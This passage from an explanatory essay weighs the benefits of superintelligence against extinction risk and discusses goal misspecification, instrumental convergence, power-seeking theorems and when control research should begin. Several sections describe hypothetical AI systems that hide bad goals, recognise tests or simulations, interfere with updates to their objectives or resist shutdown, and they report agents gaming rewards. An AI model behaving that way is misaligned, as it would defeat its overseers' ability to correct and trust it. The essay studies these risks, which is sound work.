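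Amodei thinks trials can become much shorter too. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that have small effects. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge study to tell its benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked ten times as well would need about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid, for example, in nine months. If a drug took about a year from start to finish instead of eight, researchers could test, correct and retest it several times in a decade rather than only once.

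The Covid vaccines are a favourable example, though, because the virus was spreading so fast that the trials recorded enough infections within months. Amodei is especially excited about drugs that would stop cancers very early, but doctors would give many of these to healthy people who might not have developed a tumour for decades. Although a large trial could detect a strong benefit fairly quickly, it would still have to run for ten years to find side effects that take that long to appear.

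AI-designed drugs have already reached patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In 2025, Xu, Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a twelve-week trial with 71 patients in China. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose could forcibly breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. This is encouraging, but the trial mainly tested safety, and the groups were too small to show whether the drug works. Some patients also stopped taking it because of liver problems.

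In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, where researchers first look seriously for a benefit, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, since the true Phase II success rate could plausibly be from 12 to 74 per cent. Still, the results are what one would expect if AI had become good at designing molecules while scarce knowledge of which targets matter in a disease remained the bottleneck.

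Amodei imagines an AI "virtual biologist" that would plan experiments, direct laboratory robots and invent new ways to measure things, as well as design molecules. The trial results so far come from much narrower systems, so they are weak evidence either way about what a superintelligence could do.

### Cleaner energy and the time it takes to build

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that widespread use of existing AI applications in factories, transport and buildings could save about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That is around 5 per cent of the emissions expected from energy that year.

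AI also uses a lot of electricity. The IEA estimated that data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and would need about 945 by 2030. Their electricity use caused around 180 million tonnes of emissions, which the IEA expected to reach 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew much faster than in its main projection. The possible savings are roughly three to five times these projected emissions.

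But the emissions are much more certain than the savings. Companies are already building the data centres, while the savings depend on firms and households adopting AI for these purposes. The IEA warned that nothing currently ensures such adoption, and that without it the overall effect could be marginal. People may also use more of whatever becomes cheaper, for instance by driving further when each trip takes less fuel.

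A superintelligence might go beyond existing applications by finding cheaper battery materials, a cleaner way to make cement or a practical design for a fusion reactor. Greater intelligence should help a lot in materials research, because there are far too many possible compounds to test and good theory narrows the search. It would probably help less with forecasting. Grid operators would welcome better forecasts of wind and sunshine, but the weather is chaotic, so even a superintelligence could predict it only a little further ahead than current forecasts do.

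If an AI published plans tomorrow for a clean power station that was cheaper than any rival, people would still have to build the stations. If existing stations last forty years and owners replace them only when they wear out, half would still be running in twenty years. Owners would scrap some sooner if a new station cost less to build and run than an old one costs to run. Even then, builders would need sites, permits, grid connections and trained workers. Meanwhile, emissions would keep adding to the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, much of which stays there for centuries.

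Other obstacles are political. Economists have long recommended taxing carbon, but many governments have avoided it because voters dislike paying more for fuel. A superintelligence could help most by making clean energy so cheap that cutting emissions no longer required much sacrifice. It could cut them faster by ignoring the objections of voters and landowners, but then it would not be under control, so keeping it under control means accepting some delay. Amodei expects an aligned AI to respect such human constraints, even though he thinks some of them are inefficient or harmful.

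### Consumption, long life and the risk of extinction

Large benefits make control more important, because people will get them only if the system does what they want. An AI that could cure cancer but pursued some other goal might cure nobody, and one that pursued a cure in the wrong way could do great harm. But people also lose more by waiting until control is ready if the benefits are large. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease, each year without it would mean tens of millions of deaths that it could have prevented.

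The Stanford economist Charles Jones put the two sides into one model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* for as long as people use it, but carries a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. People should keep using it until consumption reaches the level *c*\* at which

*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/δ.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year adds consumption of *g* but risks, with probability δ, losing lives worth *v*. Standard estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

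In Jones's example, the AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The ratio *g*/δ is then 10, so people should use the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5, which is already below *v*, so they should not start at all.

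Jones says he made up the two risk figures. He finds that the answer depends strongly on them and on γ. In a second version of the model, the AI carries a single risk of extinction when people first adopt it, and it may also halve the yearly death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
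|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, well-being from consumption has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are fairly close to it. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify only a small risk. Extra years of life aren't subject to this ceiling, so they justify a much larger risk. Unless γ is close to 1, a case for taking large risks depends far more on medicine than on economic growth.

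Caring more about future generations does not always lower the acceptable risk of extinction in Jones's model. Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year and a new technology would double how long they live. If every year of life counts equally, whenever it is lived, doubling lifespans doubles the total value, so taking a 50 per cent chance of extinction to get the technology would leave the expected total unchanged. This result depends on the model's assumption that a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

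He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Tom Houlden's extension of the model (2024) adds the option of a pause. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases where he had previously found that it was not.

### How long it is worth waiting

Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about control, has since examined the harm that waiting would do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting is not safe either.

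His simplest calculation compares an immediate launch with none at all. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would end ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

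which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That threshold depends heavily on Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years. Amodei guesses that people could live to 150, which would give a 30-year-old 120 more years and lower the threshold to 67 per cent. If a launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. If superintelligence cured cancer but did nothing else for health, and this added three years to the average life because people who escape cancer still die of something else, the threshold would be 7 per cent. The threshold also falls if people care less about the distant future. With Bostrom's 1,400 years and future benefits discounted by 3 per cent a year, it is about 44 per cent.

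The choice becomes more realistic when people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *P* be the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, *k* the proportion by which research reduces that chance each year, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In Bostrom's basic model, it pays to keep waiting as long as

*k* × *P* > *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

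The left side is the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe. The right side is roughly the chance that a person dies during the year but would have survived the launch. If *P* is 20 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the right side is also about 2 points. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore gives a best wait of only eight months. If *P* is 50 per cent, the left side is about 5 points in the first year and the right side is little more than 1, so the best wait is 9.4 years.

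Slow research does not necessarily justify a longer wait. If research reduced the risk by only 1 per cent a year, launching immediately would be the better choice in the model even at a 50 per cent risk, because most people alive today would die before the system became much safer.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first capable system exists, when researchers can study the system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, this system is five years away, and research until then cuts the risk that launching it kills everyone by 5 per cent a year. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for a year after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years before launching, which still leaves a risk of about one in five. Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly and pausing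 briefly before its full use ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

These results follow from counting only the welfare of people alive today. Bostrom does this deliberately and says other considerations matter too. In 2003, he counted future people as well and found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. But even among people alive today, many want their children to have descendants, or humanity to continue after them, and a calculation based on life-years leaves those wishes out. It also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. And unlike a patient choosing surgery, whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone.

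The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models don't on their own support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In the models, a longer wait is better if ordinary medicine, perhaps helped by weaker AI, makes progress against ageing first. In a scenario where the first capable system already exists and the risk is 50 per cent, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates have fallen to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence.

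The large benefits of superintelligence are a reason not to postpone it, but they generally strengthen the case for starting research on how to control it early. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch is 9.4 years. If earlier research had already halved the starting risk, the best wait would be 2.8 years. About 62 million people die each year, so roughly 400 million would die during the additional 6.6 years of waiting, and on Bostrom's assumptions superintelligence could have prevented most of those deaths. If developers launched without waiting, the same early research would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

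## How a superintelligence's goals could diverge from human interests

Premise 3 is that a superintelligence's goals may diverge from human interests. This could happen without a malicious designer, if people stated a goal badly or if training produced a goal that nobody chose. The amount of harm would depend on what the goal left out and what the system did to achieve it.

### Goals that leave something out

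In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours the system has read all the medical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds (quoted in David Thorstad, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). In another of Russell's examples, described in the NZ Herald, people ask an AI to fight ocean acidification, and its solution uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

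Both systems do what people asked, but the requests left out things so obvious that nobody would mention them to a human assistant. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. According to The New World, Russell regrets missing it in his 1994 AI textbook.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze when leaving something a person values out of a robot's objective does harm. In their model, the person values several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The robot has a fixed objective that includes only some of these features, and it keeps changing the world to score higher. They prove that the world's value to the person will eventually fall below any given level if two conditions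 hold. First, any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either physically impossible or very bad for the person. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough to be disastrous. The theorem holds whatever method the robot uses to raise its score.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between controlling the acidity of the oceans, *a*, and keeping oxygen in the air, *o*. People value the result at

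ln(*a*) + ln(*o*),

where the logarithms mean that an extra unit of either is worth less the more of it there already is. The system's objective is only to raise *a*.

| Acidity control (*a*) | Oxygen (*o*) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At first the system makes people better off, because acidity control is scarce and oxygen is plentiful. Beyond 50 units it starts to do harm, and beyond 80 units, people would have been better off if they had never switched it on. The value has no lower limit, because each further tenfold cut in oxygen lowers it by another 2.3. Early success would therefore be poor evidence that the objective was good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a simulated recommendation system that pursues advertising revenue and engagement but ignores content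 diversity and community well-being.

Leaving something out entirely is much worse than valuing it slightly too little. If the system cared about oxygen but gave acidity control 1.5 times as much weight, it would stop at 60 and 40, where the value is 7.78 and people would hardly notice the difference. If it gave acidity control nine times as much weight, it would stop at 90 and 10, where the value is 6.80, which is worse than the starting point. So a superintelligence with imperfect goals isn't necessarily dangerous. Thorstad's example is a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but hardly a threat to humanity.

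The model also contains two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted feature unchanged, which is hard to arrange when nobody has a complete list of them. The second is for people to watch the robot and update its objective at regular intervals. In the example, somebody who noticed the falling oxygen at 50 units could add oxygen to the objective, and the system would stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement, but only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with the updates. A superintelligence could easily be too fast for its supervisors, and it might also have reasons to interfere.

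### Goals mislearned in training

A natural reply to Russell is that a superintelligence would know that people don't want tumours. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old language model, whether it would infect everyone to speed up the research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, Marquart (2017) had written that Benya Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that a system told to cure cancer "without doing anything bad" might not understand what counts as bad. That worry looks weaker now, and some researchers think alignment in general is proving easier than they feared.

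But a system can understand what people want without aiming at it. A successful fraudster understands what his victims want. GPT-4o's answer is also only a claim about what it would do, made in a conversation where nothing was at stake. Whether a superintelligence would act on its understanding depends on the goals that training gives it, and designers of modern AI don't write those goals directly. They reward a system for some behaviour and hope it learns the goal they had in mind.

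Designers sometimes reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a simulated agent whose designers wanted healthy tomatoes but rewarded it for seeing few dry ones. The agent put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry tomatoes, and it stopped watering.

At other times the reward is right but the system still learns the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue keys for their own sake. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were abundant, learned to chop as fast as possible and then destroyed the forest in new surroundings. During training, nobody could have distinguished either agent from one with the intended goal by its performance.

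Language systems have also learned things nobody intended. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes systems that learned from their training data to link certain jobs with one sex. But a biased association is very different from a goal, and the agents with the keys and trees were very simple. Thorstad argues that a system trained on nearly all of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes, and that no known example comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

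Broad training helps because it leaves fewer really new situations, but it can't easily include one in which nobody could stop the system. A superintelligence might at some point be in that situation, and its designers can't safely put it there to see what it does. They could simulate the situation, but a sufficiently capable system might recognise the simulation. If its goals were bad, it would then have a reason to hide them so that people wouldn't try to correct them.

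### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something that a system pursues for its own sake. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the examples of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or turn the Earth into a tetrahedron. If the thesis is right, even a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily work out which goals are worth having.

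If intelligence is skill at achieving goals, it is hard to see what would prevent a superintelligence from having goals that conflict with human interests. For example, a programmer can reverse a chess engine's goal so that it tries to get checkmated. The engine will then use the same search, just as skillfully, to find the weakest moves instead of the strongest.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Gallow points out that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. The thesis therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence's goals will diverge from ours, only that intelligence alone would not prevent it.

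In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to combining the orthogonality thesis with predictions of superintelligence, arguing that the two rely on different meanings of "intelligence". The predictions concern human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. Orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which finds the means to a given goal. A machine with general intelligence might examine a terrible goal and drop it. One with only instrumental intelligence couldn't do that, but they see no reason to expect such a machine to become superintelligent.

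The second half of this argument is doubtful. Premise 1 only requires the machine to outperform people at intellectual tasks, and it could design better machines, win wars and persuade voters without asking whether its goal was worthwhile. Moral philosophy is also an intellectual task, so a superintelligence would probably be good at it, but that doesn't guarantee acting on its conclusions. To judge its goals, the machine would need a standard. If that standard came from the goals it already had, a machine that valued only paperclips would conclude that it was right to do so.

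Müller and Cannon's argument would be stronger if, as some philosophers believe, there were moral truths that motivated anyone who understood them. The existence of intelligent, cruel people is some evidence against this view, although one could always reply that they haven't understood those truths well enough.

### Different goals, similar means

A strange goal need not be dangerous. A machine whose only goal was to dance might do no harm. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things along the way, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and gaining better technology and more resources, all of which would help with almost any final goal.

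A machine must survive to achieve its goal, or as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a coffee-fetching robot needs to survive only until it has brought the coffee, whereas a system with a broad, long-term goal would have much larger-scale reasons to survive. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turned the planet into computers to do it. The goal is harmless, but the machine has no reason to stop at any particular amount of computing power.

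Bostrom infers what a system would probably do from what would be useful to it. Gallow and Thorstad both object to this inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things and would probably fail. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that most people who want some power don't want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on systems being willing to pursue power even at the cost of permanently disempowering humanity, not just on their wanting some power.

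Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which want power but don't usually wipe out every rival, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on foreigners' welfare. This is a fair point, but an AI system that placed only a modest value on human welfare might leave people with only a small share of resources. In the oxygen example, a system that weighted acidity control 99 times as heavily as oxygen would leave people with 1 unit out of 100.

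Some people reply to Gallow that the drawbacks of seeking power would be much smaller for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something one doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. But he also names the chance of failure as a reason not to pursue something, and a more capable machine would fail less often, whatever it wanted. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that the thesis is more likely to predict how AI systems behave if they have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. People rarely have that chance, so their restraint is weaker evidence than it seems of how a machine that had it would behave.

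### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. They study an agent in a world with a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent always chooses the course that earns it the most reward. They define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an agent that starts there can do on average across many reward functions:

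Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for being in *s*, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

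In one of their examples, the agent stands at a junction that it can't return to after leaving. One exit leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left with one spot where it can stay, and a third to a room on the right with two such spots. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If the agent could choose freely among 99 such spots, its power would be 0.99.

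Now suppose that the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. For each reward function that makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping the rewards for shutdown and a spot in the right-hand room gives a reward function that makes shutdown worse than that spot. So whatever the initial rewards, at least half of the ways of rearranging them among the states make it best to avoid shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raise this to at least three-quarters, which makes sense because shutdown is only one of four places where the agent can stay for good.

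The general result is that when one set of options contains a copy of another, most reward functions favour the larger set. "Most" means at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*, where being eaten by a ghost ends the game and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions make it best to stay alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

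These results apply to agents that always make the best possible choice, in finite, fully observable worlds with the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks don't meet these conditions and that even superhuman systems are seldom optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They say nobody yet has a formal account of when seeking power, in their sense, takes power from others.

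Thorstad doubts that counting reward functions helps much in predicting behaviour. Suppose that engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would now favour going there. If real agents would do so, engineers could easily avert the danger by building Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is effectively the same as shutdown, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

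The second possibility seems right. A running system can do many things that a switched-off one cannot, but the number depends on how one divides them up.

Thorstad also points out that designers don't pick reward functions at random. He uses the example of himself helping an old lady at a crossing. There are far more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would have him rob or blackmail her. But he doesn't help her by luck, because his upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and training might do the same for a machine. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

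### A machine with random desires

Gallow asks how much convergence would remain if we knew nothing about a machine's desires. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. He treats these numbers as random, so she is no more likely to favor one outcome than another. Given any two actions, she is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would gain her vast resources.

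When Sia has three or more options, her choice is slightly biased towards actions that leave less to chance. The score for an action with many possible results is an average of many random numbers, which tends to be middling. An action with one certain result is scored by a single random number, which is more often very high or very low, so it is more likely to get the top score. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing three actions are 38, 33 and 29 per cent, rather than a third each. This bias doesn't clearly favour the items on Bostrom's list. Making herself more intelligent might even leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what she would choose afterwards.

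Gallow does find that Sia would be biased towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom thought, and towards choices that leave her more options later. He finds no such bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. His results are weaker than those of Turner and colleagues partly because he lets Sia care about what she does as well as the outcome. If she loves calculating the digits of π, for example, she may not want to stop in order to turn humanity into computers. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

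Real systems, however, won't have random desires. Companies train AI to finish tasks that people will pay for, such as writing software or running a business, and money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for most of these. Trained systems may therefore be more likely to seek these things than systems with goals drawn at random from all possible ones. But training also makes a system more likely to care about the people it works for, so the fact that its desires aren't random could support either side. Gallow thinks careful empirical work will give us better knowledge of the dangers. His conclusion is compatible with premise 3, which is much weaker than Bostrom's claim about the default outcome.

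The tendency to keep one's goals matters most for control, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy works only if people can keep changing the objective. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires a system to keep its goals. They argue that instrumental rationality is about taking the means to the goals one has, and a system that gives up a goal no longer has that goal to fail. A reply on the forum LessWrong is that people may well build machines that judge the future by their own current values, as humans often do. Such a machine would treat a change of goal as a loss, even if rationality didn't require it to.

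Designers could try to build machines that are uncertain about their objectives. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Nobody has proved either conjecture, but if they are true, the danger depends on how certain a machine is of its goals as well as on what the goals are.

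### Evidence from real systems

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) accepts that these criticisms do not remove the safety concern, but argues that they change what the evidence has to show. It uses a test called InstrumentalEval, which gives a model six kinds of task based on the classic convergent goals and has another model score each answer from 0 to 1. The test counts how often a model scores above 0.5. Such tests measure what a model writes, which might not match what it does. It might describe a plan to avoid being switched off but never carry it out, or give a reassuring answer but not act on it.

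The agents with the bucket, the keys and the trees all acted in ways their designers hadn't intended, but none of them tried to gain power over anyone or to avoid being switched off. Their behavior is therefore better evidence for premise 3 than for instrumental convergence.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that researchers would need much more evidence than they have to show that shutting down advanced AI will be catastrophically difficult. Instrumental convergence does not show this either without substantial further assumptions, such as how a system would weigh staying switched on against its other goals.

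When a current AI system does something its designers didn't want, the implications for superintelligence depend on the cause. If the system misunderstood its instructions, more intelligent systems might make the mistake less often. If it understood them but gave more weight to another goal, more intelligence would mainly make it better at achieving that goal. Researchers can try to identify the cause by stating the instructions more clearly, which should remove a misunderstanding but not a conflicting goal. This test becomes less reliable as systems get better at recognising tests.

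## Whether a problem that lies in the future needs work now

Premise 4 is that control takes years to develop and must be ready before a superintelligence exists. Many people who expect AI to surpass humans one day reject this premise because they think that day is too far off to matter yet. Much of the early argument between them and AI safety researchers used analogies.

### Aliens, Mars and an asteroid

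In the 2014 newspaper article *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply "call us when you get here" and carry on as before. But they wrote that the world was treating AI in more or less this way, with little serious research on the risks outside a few non-profit institutes.

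The story shows that it can be foolish to ignore something just because it is decades away. But the message tells people that the aliens are coming and roughly when, and nobody has had such a message about superintelligence. The story also doesn't show what people should do in the meantime. A government that knew only that the aliens were superior could set up a committee but could hardly design a defence.

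Andrew Ng, who made his comparison with overpopulation on Mars the following year, had a very different view of the dates. Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which quotes the remark, reports that he thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese texts in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of them. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet. Fortune (2016) reports that he told a conference he didn't object to committees on the problem but didn't want to sit on one.

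Ng's doubt that anyone could do useful work on the problem concerns premise 5. His view of how far off human-level AI was seemed reasonable in 2015, but it looks weaker now. AI models still learn from far more text than any person reads, yet the best complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert a working week. Their inefficient learning hasn't prevented that, so it is poor evidence that human-level AI is centuries away.

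In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replied to Ng that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency project at once, because they couldn't say in advance how long the work would take. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy similarly say that safety mechanisms may take longer to develop than superintelligence.

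Russell also thought Ng's analogy with Mars was wrong. Nobody is trying to move billions of people there, but companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He compared this work to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

That correction is fair, since heavy spending makes an early arrival more likely, but it is less convincing as a reason to start on control early. Anyone organising such a voyage would arrange for air before launch, because the need is obvious and the passengers would refuse to board without it. AI companies might deal with control in the same way, unless they are in too much of a hurry or wrongly believe that their method works. The asteroid is the better analogy, although its date and danger are certain, unlike those of superintelligence.

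### What a poll of AI researchers could settle

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the fellows were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a machine to be far better than any person at things including wisdom, social skills and scientific creativity. They were then asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

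Of the eighty fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat, whereas Bostrom had. In Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and he was worried. They added that Etzioni's results could also have been reported under the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence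 is inevitable. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom but maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data.

Dafoe and Russell are right about what the poll asked. Its answers also leave out how likely each fellow thought an earlier arrival was, which matters most for timing. Each fellow had to pick one period, so someone who saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have chosen "more than 25 years", as would someone who expected it in five centuries. If control takes ten years to develop, the first has good reason to start soon, while the second has very little.

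Dafoe and Russell also warn against betting that a technology will never arrive. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But we can't infer from one mistake how often experts wrongly dismiss a technology, and AI researchers have often made the opposite mistake of expecting advances too soon. The first atomic bomb also came almost twelve years after Szilard's idea, so even this surprise left some time to prepare.

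### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence has the same chance of arriving in every year, that control takes ten years of research, and that it is of no use until it is finished. Let *M* be the median time until arrival, *L* the lead time and *d* the delay before work starts, all in years. The chance that control comes too late is then

1 − (½)^((*d* + *L*)/*M*).

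| Median arrival | Chance of arrival each year | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 4.2% | 35% | 48% |
| 24 years | 2.8% | 25% | 35% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 7% | 10% |

The first two medians fall in 2042 and 2050 when counted from 2026. Recent expert surveys have produced these dates for milestones around human-level AI. The third median is for people who think those surveys are far too optimistic about progress.

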